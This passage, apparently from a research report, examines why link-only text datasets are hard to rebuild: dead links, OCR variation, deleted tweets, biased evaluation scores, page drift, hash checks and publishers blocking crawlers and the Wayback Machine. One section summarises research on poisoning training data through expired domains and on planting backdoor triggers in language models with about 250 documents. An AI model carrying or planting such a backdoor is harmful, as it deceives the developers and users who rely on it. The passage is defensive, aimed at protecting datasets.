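A quarter of the web pages no longer existed at their addresses. Current robots.txt files disallowed another 21 percent, and 13 percent were on domains that no longer led to a server. Many of the pages behind robots.txt may still be online, and a university relying on Article 3, under which opt-outs have no effect, might lawfully copy them with a different program. Even if all of them were available, the download rate for web pages would rise only to about 57 percent.

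Older pages were much harder to recover. The tool downloaded 19 percent of the web pages from the February 2013 crawl and 75 percent of those from June 2025. For PDFs, the figures were 18 and 83 percent. A quarter of the newest web pages could not be downloaded after only 14 months, though some of these were excluded by robots.txt, which can block a page of any age. Losses appear to slow over time, since at that early rate only about 4 percent of the 2013 web pages would have been left.

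A rebuilt copy is therefore weighted towards recent pages. A user who starts with equal numbers of pages from the 2013 and 2025 crawls ends up with about four from 2025 for every one from 2013. Pages with high quality scores were also more likely to download successfully, partly because they tended to be newer. Idahl and colleagues present the download rates as "an estimate of what the present framework costs a single curated corpus".

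### Why an unchanged PDF can give different text

A new date or footer on a web page is enough to prevent an exact match. PDFs change less, and 56 percent of the ones the tool downloaded were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files. But only 36 percent of those identical files produced the stored text.

The rebuilt text can differ because of the software that extracts it from the PDFs. Idahl and colleagues converted each page to an image and used a neural network to recognise the text, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Such a network scores the possible next characters or word fragments and usually picks the highest-scoring one. The scores come from long sums of rounded numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the graphics chip and on how many pages it processes at once. A different order can change the last decimal places, which may be enough to swap "rn"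 and "m" if their scores are almost equal. The network then continues from the changed text.

Longer documents are less likely to be rebuilt exactly. If each page has a 95 percent chance of coming out the same on a second run, independently of the others, a 20-page paper has only a 36 percent chance of coming out the same from start to finish.

The 8 percent figure for PDFs therefore understates how many source files survived unchanged. The identical files made up 23 percent of all PDF records, and all of them could have matched if the extraction software had always given the same output. A dataset creator can help users tell a changed source file from a change in extraction by publishing one hash of the source file and another of the extracted text. If only the text hash differs, the software caused the mismatch.

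Repeating the OCR also takes a lot of computing time. Idahl and colleagues used around 10,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres, to read 15 million PDFs. At that rate, extracting text from every PDF that is still available would take almost 3,000 hours.

### Live links to news articles

GDELT, a project that monitors online news around the world, publishes a link to each article and machine-generated notes on it, such as the people and places it mentions, but not the text, so it works much like a very large link-only release. For *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, Klimin (2026) tried in October 2026 to download 577,221 English-language articles that GDELT had recorded between 2020 and 2025. This yielded 193,550 usable articles, or 33.5 percent. The share was 27 percent for articles from 2020 and 43 percent for those from 2025.

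More of the links worked than these figures suggest, because Klimin also discarded very short texts, pages in other languages, and articles nearly identical to others. Someone rebuilding a fixed list would keep the near-duplicates. But a simple count of working links might include access-denied notices, which would be useless to that person as well.

*Collecting 1.5 Million Multilingual News Stories' URLs* (2023), a blog post from a web-archiving group at Old Dominion University, gives good evidence that a news outlet can keep stories online for decades. It describes a list of more than 1.5 million links to stories from Al Jazeera's Arabic and English sites, Al Arabiya and Arab News. The stories go back to 1999, yet only about 1,000 links failed. However, the list came from the outlets' current sitemaps, which normally leave out articles the publisher has already deleted, so it doesn't measure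 how many stories are no longer online.

The post also points out that news outlets change their publishing systems every few years and often redirect the old addresses to new ones. A reconstruction script should follow these redirects, or it will report live articles as missing.

Retrying dead links later seems to recover little. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a paper on a collection of Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite, reports that retrying a sample of failed downloads several weeks later produced usable text from only two more pages.

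Some rebuilding programs replace dead links, which hides the loss. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) wanted exactly 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a link-only collection of disaster images. Whenever a download failed permanently, their program took another address from the 1.7 million that remained. A second team using the same method a year later would also finish with 100,000 pictures, but some would be different. The same would happen with articles. A user who checked only the number of rows would think the dataset was complete.

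### Rebuilding 18 days of news from archives

An outage from 14 June to 2 July 2025 left GDELT without article records for 1,665 consecutive 15-minute periods. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) searched the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl for articles published during the outage and generated new records from their text.

The search produced 281,620 usable records, about nine in ten of them from the Wayback Machine. The total is about 14 percent of the roughly 2.07 million articles GDELT would normally have recorded, judging by the surrounding weeks. Klimin aimed for only about 30 percent, so archives could probably supply more, but the search reached less than half of that target. Of the 5,548 news sources Klimin selected, 529 had no archived addresses for the period, and another 713 had addresses but no retrievable text.

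The archives had saved most of these articles soon after publication. For articles whose publication time Klimin knew to the minute, the median delay was 5.7 hours for the Wayback Machine and 1.2 hours for Common Crawl. A live page downloaded a year later has had much more time to change.

The recovered articles weren't a representative sample, though. Klimin measured tone as the percentage of positive words minus the percentage of negative words. The rebuilt records averaged −0.64, about 0.3 points higher than GDELT's average of about −0.95 for the same news sources in the same proportions. The difference in sources hid this gap in the unadjusted comparison, where GDELT's own records from the weeks before and after averaged −0.68 and −0.66.

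Klimin then tried the method on a week for which GDELT's records were intact. The gap that week was 0.7 points, so users can't subtract a fixed amount from the rebuilt scores. Klimin advises against using the dataset for complete counts and recommends checking for jumps in tone and subject at the start and end of the outage.

ReGKG-2025 was harder to build than most reconstructions because Klimin had no list of the missing articles. Later users don't have to search for articles if the dataset's creator records each one's archived address or WARC position from the start, as Klimin did for the rebuilt records.

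Lazzaroni and colleagues built Infini-News from captures that Common Crawl made soon after the articles were published, so a list of its identifiers remains usable after the live pages disappear. But the collection contains only the articles that Common Crawl saved, and many publishers now block its crawler.

### When the code stops working

A reconstruction script can also fail even when every link still works. NewsQA's script, for example, depends on an outdated version of Python. A change at Hugging Face in July 2025 affected many datasets at once.

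Many researchers download datasets from Hugging Face with its Python library, *datasets*. The library used to support loading scripts, which came with a dataset and prepared it on the user's computer. Some scripts only unpacked stored files, while others downloaded material from elsewhere. Users had to turn on a setting to confirm they trusted a script. Version 4.0.0 of the library removed both the setting and support for loading scripts.

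GAIA, a set of questions for testing AI assistants, was one of the datasets that stopped loading. NelsonGc reported the problem on its Hugging Face page in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, and someone replied that nobody had yet had time to convert the dataset. CoNLL-2003, the set of labelled Reuters stories, failed in the same way. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone suggested a copy that didn't need a script. *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, another forum thread, recommends installing an older version of the library, and possibly of a second library that works with it.

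Using an old library and converting the dataset are both poor solutions for a link-only release. The old library will eventually stop working with newer software. Conversion stores the finished data in a standard file, which would put the publisher's text into the release. A creator who wants to avoid that has to offer the script separately and maintain it without support from the library.

The software that extracts the text from a page also changes. Idahl and colleagues used version 2.0.0 of Trafilatura, a widely used extractor. By October 2026, when Klimin downloaded the GDELT articles, Trafilatura had reached version 2.3.0. Anyone maintaining a tool meant to rebuild exact copies has to keep the old version working for as long as the dataset is in use.

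### Tweets that disappear

Twitter, now X, let researchers publish large collections only as lists of tweet IDs. Several teams have since downloaded old collections again to see how much was still available. *On Building a Reusable Twitter Corpus* (McCreadie, Soboroff and colleagues, 2012) reports that 21.2 percent of the tweets in Tweets2011, a collection of 16.1 million for testing search software, were unavailable about nine months after they were posted.

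*A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) tested 30 collections about events such as elections, storms and terrorist attacks. *Finally, a Downloadable Test Collection of Tweets* (Sequiera and Lin, 2017) used Twitter's deletion messages to track the search collection Tweets2013 for almost four years. *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) sampled the datasets behind 16 political science papers a month before Twitter suspended its academic data service. Küpfer classed datasets about disinformation, hate speech, violence, terrorism or bots as sensitive.

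| Collection | Date of test | Still available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets2011, 16.1 million tweets | November 2011 | 79% | McCreadie and colleagues |
| 30 events from 2012 to 2016, 147 million tweets | May 2016 | 81% | Zubiaga |
| Tweets2013, 259 million tweets | End of 2016 | 81% | Sequiera and Lin |
| Ten nonsensitive political datasets | May 2023 | 78% | Küpfer |
| Six sensitive political datasets | May 2023 | 36% | Küpfer |
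| 215,923 violent tweets around the 2020 US election | November 2022 | 16% | Küpfer |

The figure for Tweets2013 slightly overstates how much can be rebuilt because it counts only deletions as losses. A tweet is also missing from a rebuilt collection if its author has protected the account, which lets only approved followers read it. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) reports that about 56 percent of missing tweets were deleted and 44 percent were protected. Protected tweets can return if the author makes the account public again.

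In these tests, a collection's subject mattered more than its age. Küpfer's sensitive and nonsensitive datasets came from papers with the same average publication year, 2020, yet the sensitive ones had lost far more. Twitter's account suspensions explained just over half of the losses among the violent tweets.

Zubiaga found no statistically significant difference in wording between the original and re-collected tweets, although details such as follower counts had changed. This is reassuring for general collections about news events, but it may not hold for datasets of threats or false stories, because moderators are more likely to remove those tweets.

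### What missing items do to a score

Suppose an evaluation set has 10,000 items and two teams each recover a random 80 percent of them. The teams will have about 6,400 items in common, because 80 percent of 80 percent is 64 percent, and each will have about 1,600 items that the other lacks. With ten teams, only about 1,070 items would be common to all.

This calculation assumes that the teams' failures are independent, as they might be if servers time out at random. A deleted page is missing for everybody, so two teams that rebuild the dataset in the same week will usually share more pages than the calculation predicts. The overlap shrinks when they work years apart or in countries that block different sites.

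Random losses barely affect the average score on a large test. If a model answers 70 percent of the full 10,000 items correctly, its score on a random 8,000 will usually be within half a point of that. The danger comes when the missing items are easier or harder than the rest:

| Items | Number | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving | 8,000 | 5,800 | 72.5% |
| Lost | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
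| Full set | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |

A team with only the surviving items will measure 72.5 percent instead of 70. The error is the share of items lost times the gap between the scores on surviving and lost items, here 0.2 × 12.5, or 2.5 points. If 64 percent of the items were lost, as with RefinedGAW's web pages, the same gap would cause an error of 8 points.

Missing items can distort models' scores without changing their ranking. This happens if the missing items are equally hard for every model, because all the scores then rise by the same amount. McCreadie and colleagues tested this with the search systems from the 2011 contest. They removed 200 tweets that had disappeared since the participants downloaded the data, then ranked the systems again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the official one, where 1 means the same order.

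This was a mild test, because the contest's judges had assessed more than 50,000 tweets and only 200 were removed. McCreadie and colleagues warned against comparing later scores with the official results, and recommended comparing systems on the same download or on downloads from about the same time.

Sequiera and Lin examined a larger loss, in Tweets2013. By the end of 2016, users had deleted almost a fifth of the collection but only 5.6 percent of the tweets that judges had marked as relevant to a search. Sequiera and Lin ran a standard search method and measured average precision, which is higher when relevant tweets rank nearer the top. The score fell from 0.312 to 0.300 if the deleted tweets stayed in the answer key, and rose to 0.316 if they were removed. The differences weren't statistically significant, but a team reporting such a score should say which answer key it used.

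Küpfer found a much more serious problem when repeating parts of Kim's 2023 study of violent tweets around the 2020 US election. One of Kim's main findings was that violent tweets targeted women in politics more than men, but this difference was close to zero in the 16 percent of tweets that Küpfer could still download. Republicans received 69 percent of the mentions in the original tweets, but about half in the surviving ones.

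Küpfer then resampled the surviving tweets to restore the original proportions by party and gender. The estimated effect for women no longer differed significantly from Kim's, although it was much less certain. This suggests the selective removal of tweets had erased the finding. Küpfer could make the correction only because Kim had published summary figures for the full dataset. A link-only release can also include such figures.

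Organisers of Twitter contests commonly deal with missing tweets more simply, by scoring every team on the tweets still available when the evaluation ends. In the contests Zubiaga describes, participants couldn't download between 9 and 15 percent of the tweets. This scoring is fair to the participants, but a team that rebuilds the dataset a year later will have fewer tweets and can't compare its score directly with theirs.

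Publishing each system's answer to every item would solve that problem. In the example with 10,000 items, a later team could recalculate an older model's score on the surviving 8,000 and compare the new model's score with it.

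## Changed and poisoned pages behind the links

A dead link at least shows up in the script's log. A page can also load normally but have different content from what the dataset's creator saw, because the publisher has edited it, the site has replaced it, or somebody else now owns the domain. Unless the script checks the text, it stores the wrong version and attaches the original labels to it.

### Pages that load without the article

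A server that handles a request successfully sends status code 200 with the page, so a script that checks only for that code can mistake any page it receives for the article. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* by requesting 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program that didn't run the pages' code. About 60 percent came back with status 200, but 20.9 percent of those lacked the page's main content. Some were block notices or tests for robots. Others were empty frames that fill with text only in a browser, or home pages sent in place of a missing article. A language model sorted the pages and probably overcounted the bad ones, since a second model's review of a sample lowered the estimate for that part of the data from 25.5 to 20 percent.

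Block notices and placeholder pages are easy to mistake for content drift. Zhang also checked the links in ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of AI-written answers with citations that experts had assessed. Among citations whose page still loaded and whose saved passage had supported the claim, 21.9 percent now seemed to lead to text that didn't support it. Excluding pages without content lowered the figure to 5.8 percent, which is the better estimate of how often the sources themselves changed. But a script that rebuilt a dataset from the same links would collect all the bad records unless it recognised block notices and placeholders.

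A script can catch most unusable pages using simple rules. Zhang's best set of rules flagged any page with fewer than 930 characters of text, any article address that redirected to the home page, and any page resembling what the site returns for an address that doesn't exist. In the reviewed sample, the rules caught 79 percent of the unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the good ones. A news dataset might need a lower length limit, since a complete news brief can be shorter than 930 characters.

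### Edits that leave the facts alone

Publishers also edit articles that stay online. Most CCFinance news addresses with repeated captures and recorded hashes had more than one hash, but Gawronsky notes that a different hash doesn't show whether the publisher added financially relevant information.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) hired journalists to label revised sentences in news articles for *NewsEdits 2.0* and trained a model on their labels. They then ran the model on *NewsEdits* (2022), a public collection of article revision histories. On rewritten sentences, 56 percent of the model's labels were for style and 9 percent for facts. On added sentences, 30 percent were for facts. The model often mislabelled factual edits, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that an article with added sentences is more likely to contain new facts than one with only a few words changed.

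The part of the page that the creator hashes also matters. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* describes monitoring 4,387 addresses for 25 weeks, during which 34.6 percent changed size at least once. Rotating advertisements were the main reason some pages kept changing. Most such changes alter a hash of the whole page but not a hash of the extracted article text.

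Drift is still common when pages are compared by similarity instead of by hash. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, compared archived and live versions of web pages cited in scientific papers from 1997 to 2012, and found that the content had drifted for more than 75 percent of the references. This is far above Zhang's 5.8 percent, partly because the links were older and partly because Jones and colleagues compared the text of whole pages, whereas Zhang checked whether a page still supported one claim. A reading test with one question per article can tolerate edits elsewhere in the text, as Zhang's measure does, but such edits can break a dataset that stores its labels as character positions.

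### Going back to the same capture

If an archive has saved the page, users can avoid this problem by fetching the same capture. CCFinance therefore records which captured copy it used and when the crawler fetched it.

A crawler may capture an article after an editor has changed it. Of the 3.66 million CCFinance records captured in 2017, 2.89 million were saved more than a week after the article's reported publication date. The delay does no harm if the dataset's creator labelled the captured text, but a creator who worked from the live page needs a capture from about the same time.

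Jones and colleagues compared the last archived capture of each referenced page before a paper's publication with the first one after it, and trusted the captures only if their texts were nearly the same. About 30 percent of the references passed, and more than a third had no usable pair of captures. Some archives save pages on request, so dataset creators could do better by having each page archived on the day an annotator reads it.

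Even an archived page may come back slightly different each time it is downloaded. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) downloaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times over 14 months, and 88 percent of them produced more than one hash. The hashes covered images, style sheets and other files as well as the page itself, so the text alone would probably have been steadier. But the main page can change too. In one case, the Internet Archive returned a different version from 2009 when a 2008 capture was requested.

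Stored WARC files avoid these problems, but the Wayback Machine, unlike Common Crawl, generally doesn't let people download them.

Users also have to trust the archive. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes storing hashes of archived pages in several independent archives, because someone who broke into one archive could change its hashes along with its pages.

### Expired domains

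Someone could also change a page on purpose so that a model trained on the rebuilt dataset learns something harmful, which security researchers call data poisoning. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that link-only datasets were vulnerable to this because domain names expire. If a newspaper closes and stops paying for its domain, someone else can register the name and decide what every link to that domain returns.

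Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets in which the links and labels were fixed but the pictures could change. In 2022, between 0.29 and 6.48 percent of the images were on expired domains, and the oldest dataset had the highest share. Not all of these domains were for sale, but the researchers estimated that anyone could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was already vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed by then.

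Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests, without serving any images, to see whether people still downloaded these datasets from the original links. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have affected. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found a domain whose new owner served different pictures, but only to show advertisements.

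Text datasets could be more exposed than image datasets in one way, because the new owner of an article's domain controls the whole training text, whereas the new owner of an image's domain can't alter the caption stored in the dataset. The risk also depends on the sources. A university will usually keep its main domain when a department's site disappears, while a local newspaper that closes may let its domain lapse.

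Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and recommended publishing a content hash for each image. Six datasets, including the three parts of LAION-5B, now do so. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged. Hashes only help if the download program checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the third-party download programs for them skipped the check.

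Hashes added years after a release can describe only a copy that somebody still has, so they won't reveal changes made to the pages before that copy was saved.

### How little altered text can affect a model

Carlini and colleagues judged the danger by the share of a dataset that an attacker could control, and earlier experiments had suggested that 0.01 percent was often enough. For language models, later work suggests that the number of altered documents matters more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents. They tested whether a model would produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although 250 documents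 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

A dataset creator therefore can't rely on a huge corpus to dilute a few bad pages. But a real attack through expired domains would be harder than the experiment, because the altered documents in the experiment went straight into the training data. A page of gibberish on the web would first have to get through a developer's quality filters. In a separate test, further training on clean text also weakened the effect.

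Developers who use a poisoned model normally may not notice the poisoning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoned models kept their full abilities on ordinary prompts and, after later training, almost never showed the planted behaviour on those prompts.

### What a hash check costs

A script that compares strict hashes will reject a tampered page, but it will also reject every page with a harmless edit. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect on Conceptual Captions, an image dataset from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on a match would lose the other 1.8 million, including any that a website had only resized. In the sample of RefinedGAW's web pages, only 5 percent would have passed.

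A similarity threshold keeps more pages, but it gives little protection against someone who knows the rule. Idahl and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8. If a 600-word article has 596 different five-word runs, someone could add 149 words of their own at the end, and the new version would score 596 out of 745, which is exactly 0.80. If the article reported a council vote, changing "approved" to "rejected" would leave a score of 0.98. Carlini and colleagues also advise against relying on similarity hashes for images, because an attacker can design an image to pass the test.

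| Method | Harmless edit | Deliberate alteration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hash | Rejects the page | Rejects the page | May discard most surviving pages |
| Similarity threshold | Usually keeps the page | Keeps the page if the alteration is small | Needs the original text or a fingerprint of it |
| Archived capture | Avoids edits made after the capture | Avoids alterations made after the capture | Many pages have no capture from the right date |

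The fingerprint in the second row could be a Simhash, a short code that changes only slightly when the text changes slightly. A dataset creator could publish one for each article without publishing the article.

For most datasets, an archived capture is the best choice if the creator worked from it, and a strict hash of the stored file can confirm that the user has the same copy. Neither the capture nor the hash protects against a page that was already corrupted when the crawler arrived. Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do will preserve it. Carlini and colleagues also note that Common Crawl has no trusted reference copy for checking its pages.

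For pages without a capture, checking who owns the domain could help keep many pages with harmless edits. Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks by looking for domains where both the images and the owner had changed, which left very few cases to investigate. A reconstruction script could similarly keep a moderately edited article if the domain still has the same owner and reject it if the domain has changed owners since the dataset's release. This wouldn't catch someone who broke into a newspaper's own site. It also wouldn't give users identical test items, so an evaluation set still needs strict hashes, even if that leaves fewer questions.

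## Who can still obtain the text

A hash check or an archived capture is useful only if the user's script can reach the page. Since 2023, many news publishers have blocked Common Crawl and AI companies' crawlers, and by mid-2026 hundreds had also restricted the Wayback Machine. These restrictions affect who can obtain the text of a link-only dataset rather than just its list of addresses.

### How news sites began shutting out crawlers

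*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 websites that supply text to three public training corpora: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used monthly copies of each site's robots.txt from the Wayback Machine, going back to January 2016, and counted a site's text as restricted if the file completely barred a crawler belonging to at least one of seven organisations: five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

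Restrictions were rare until 2023, when OpenAI and Google published names for their AI crawlers that website owners could block in robots.txt. Among the largest sources, restricted sites held less than 3 percent of the tokens in April 2023 and between 20 and 33 percent a year later, depending on the corpus. For news sites, the share rose from 3 to nearly 45 percent. Across each full corpus, the restricted share reached only 5 to 7 percent, because most small websites hadn't changed their rules.

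Anyone who already had a copy of C4 still had all of it. The figures estimate what a developer who obeyed the new rules would have missed by collecting the same sites again in 2024. People who rebuild a link-only news dataset are in a similar position, although their scripts may not use any of the crawler names listed in the rules.

The number of news sites with such rules has kept growing. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) tracks about 3,300 sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable. The share blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, rose from under 5 percent in September 2023 to 33 percent in January 2024 and 48 percent by May 2025.

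Large publishers are stricter. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79 percent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites refuse at least one AI training crawler. The figure comes from BuzzStream, a marketing software company. According to Search Engine Journal, the same study found that 75 percent refuse CCBot, which the nonprofit Common Crawl runs, and 62 percent refuse OpenAI's GPTBot.

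Two counts from 2026 cover other samples. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, gives results for about 500 publishers. *State of Web Access 2026* is from Zyte, a company that sells web scraping services.

| Count | News sites | Refuse CCBot | Refuse at least one AI crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, September 2023 | About 3,300 rated reputable | 5% | 23% |
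| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, May 2025 | The same list | 48% | 60% |
| BuzzStream, reported January 2026 | Almost 100 of the largest in the UK and US | 75% | 79% |
| IPTC, 2026 | About 500 publishers | 41% | 49% |
| Zyte, 2026 | Newspapers in a general sample of websites | Not given | 64% |

The studies' samples differ too much to show a trend. In IPTC's sample, half of the publishers refuse none of the 63 crawlers and tools it tracks. About a quarter refuse more than 20, which is about half of those that refuse any.

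### Rules that catch a researcher's script

A rule against CCBot doesn't apply to a student's reconstruction script, but other rules may. IPTC found that 18 percent of publishers refuse Scrapy and 8 percent refuse news-please, two free programs for collecting web pages. Some sites refuse every crawler with a single wildcard rule. Longpre and colleagues attribute many of these wildcard rules to the burden of listing AI crawlers one by one, and warn that the rules also shut out academic crawlers.

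Some servers also refuse to send the page. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under a name of their own, then repeated the request, changing only the name to "ClaudeBot", Anthropic's crawler. About a quarter of the reputable news sites that had answered the first request refused the second. Those servers filtered requests by name, so a script could probably have got the page by posing as an ordinary browser. A researcher who identifies the script honestly is therefore more likely to be blocked than one who disguises it, though disguising it carries legal risks.

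A university in the EU may lawfully ignore an opt-out under Article 3, but the newspaper's server can still block its requests. Many collectors not covered by this exception ignore the rules anyway. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, cite a report that 30 percent of all web scrapes violate explicit robots.txt instructions. If that is right, the restrictions keep careful users from getting text that less careful ones still collect.

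### Common Crawl's Opt-Out Registry

A script that reads Common Crawl's stored files doesn't contact the newspaper's server, so the server can't block it. The main warning for people who run such a script is the Opt-Out Registry, which Common Crawl started on 17 September 2025 and promised to update as new legal requests arrived. Besides the BBC and *The Guardian*, Tobitt names *The Washington Post*, News Corp, Reuters, *Le Monde* and Hearst Newspapers among the entries.

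The registry covers legal requests, whereas robots.txt contains the site owner's rules for crawlers. A publisher may have used only one of them, so a user who wants to respect opt-outs has to check both. Dataset creators can compare their links with the registry before each release and drop the listed sites. A company relying on Article 4 has an extra reason to check, because an old capture won't include a refusal that the publisher sent by letter years later. The directive doesn't specify whether an entry in a third party's spreadsheet counts as a machine-readable reservation, but a company that ignored one could hardly claim that it couldn't have known.

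A listed site's older pages remain in Common Crawl's files. If Common Crawl deleted them, as Digital Content Next has demanded for its members, only people who had already downloaded them would still have copies.

### Why publishers block the Wayback Machine

More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access to their content, Deck and Tameez reported in May 2026 for Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. The outlets belong to chains that include McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing. National newspapers began limiting access earlier, and European media are doing the same, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*.

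News publishers restrict the Internet Archive in different ways. *The New York Times* imposed a "hard block" in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* still lets the Archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and out of the API that other programs use.

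Publishers fear that AI companies will use the Internet Archive to get articles they can no longer take from newspapers' own sites. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes someone at *The Guardian* who called the Archive's API "an obvious place" for those companies to plug in their machines. The *Times* objected that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to its articles without authorisation. Reddit blocked the Archive in 2025 because it was selling the same posts to AI companies and didn't want a free copy to compete, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

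There is little evidence that AI companies use the Archive this way. The Next Web cites a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found Internet Archive data in major training datasets, which gives some reason for concern. But that doesn't show that anyone collected a particular newspaper's articles through the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive quotes Deck as saying that none of the publishers the Nieman Lab reporters spoke to could name an AI company that had done so, and that many were acting out of fear of what might happen.

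Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He writes that the service is for human readers and that the Archive limits how fast visitors can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new scraping patterns. He concedes that these defences could improve and says the Archive is working on them with publishers.

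The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) reprints the group's argument that the blocks will erase part of the web's history without stopping AI. They probably won't stop AI, because large developers have older crawls and licences. Publishers can still gain from closing one free source, even if others stay open. The library comparison is also imperfect, because a bound newspaper serves one reader at a time, while an API can serve thousands of programs.

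The argument about history is stronger. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. From its own analysis, the Archive reports that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15 percent of the pages that would otherwise have vanished. It also reports that more than 100 news articles a month cite or rely on the Wayback Machine's material.

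### What the blocks do to archived links

A block on the Archive's crawler prevents new captures but normally leaves old ones in place. XSum's script can still request BBC pages that the Archive saved before 2018. Someone building a similar test from 2026 articles can't get archived links to articles in a newspaper that blocks the Archive, and would have to use live links or negotiate with the publisher.

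*The Guardian*'s method can also break existing datasets. If a script requests one of the newspaper's articles through the API or the public pages, the request will return nothing, even though the Archive may still hold the file that the dataset's content hash describes.

Graham's rate limits are meant to reassure publishers, but they also slow down reconstruction scripts. If the Archive allowed 15 requests a minute, XSum's 226,711 pages would take ten and a half days to download, and Newsroom's 1.3 million would take 60 days. A user could shorten this by spreading requests over many machines, but the Archive watches for that kind of pattern.

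When a dataset contains only live links, the Wayback Machine can supply only some of the pages that later disappear. By the Internet Archive's figures, a list of 10,000 ordinary web pages from 2013 would have about 3,800 dead links after ten years, and the Archive could supply around 570 of those pages. News is probably better archived than the average page, but new gaps will appear wherever publishers block the Archive's crawler.

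The blocks could also make old opt-outs harder to prove, because the Internet Archive can't save the robots.txt file of a site it can't visit. Both Longpre and colleagues and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues relied on the Archive's Wayback Machine for past versions of robots.txt. A company might need the same record to show that a newspaper had not opted out on the day the company copied an article.

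### Four users with the same list

| User | Older articles | Recent articles from sites that refuse crawlers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with an early crawl or a licence | Often already on its servers | Through a publisher's licensed feed | Licence fees |
| Funded laboratory | Can process Common Crawl's files | Only by negotiating access | Computing and staff time |
| Student | Can rebuild small datasets | Few, beyond what a university subscription allows | Weeks of waiting |
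| Researcher behind a national block | Only from hosts the network allows | Very few | Depends on finding a host within reach |

**The company** can license articles from a site that blocks its crawler. FT Strategies, a consultancy owned by the *Financial Times*, notes that a publisher may block a public crawler but supply the text through a licensed feed or archive. The Associated Press, for example, blocks GPTBot but has an agreement with OpenAI. *TIME* and *The Wall Street Journal* also have agreements with OpenAI but allow its crawlers. The consultancy lists 48 announced agreements covering 30 publishers' websites, so even rich companies have licences for only a small part of the press. Few universities could afford what Meta pays News Corp.

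Each laboratory's costs are lower but still substantial. If an H100 chip costs $3 an hour, extracting the text from RefinedGAW's surviving PDFs would cost about $9,000.

For a student, bandwidth alone can rule out a large dataset. The 180 terabytes of raw files behind Infini-News would take 40 hours to download over a university connection of 10 gigabits per second, and five and a half months over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. A small dataset is manageable, but respecting a site's crawl delay adds time. If a newspaper's robots.txt specifies 30 seconds between requests, downloading 10,000 of its articles takes three and a half days.

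A researcher behind a national block may be unable to get the text, regardless of time or money. The ProtestNews participant in Iran could have worked only on the third task, for which Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues had shared the text itself. One case doesn't show how common the problem is. Location can matter in other cases too, and an individual researcher usually has only one location to try from. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each robots.txt from seven parts of the world, in case responses differed by region, and kept the most permissive one.

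Repeated downloads also add to the load on publishers' servers. Common Crawl distinguishes its crawling from scraping, which tends to focus on particular pages or websites and often ignores server load. A reconstruction script also targets particular pages, even if it pauses between requests. If 800 people each downloaded the articles from a list of 10,000 live links, newspapers would receive eight million requests instead of the 10,000 needed for a single collection. At 100 kilobytes a page, that is 800 gigabytes of traffic. A national newspaper would barely notice this over a year, but a small local site could slow down if several people ran the script at once without pauses.

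### Early copies and publishers' control

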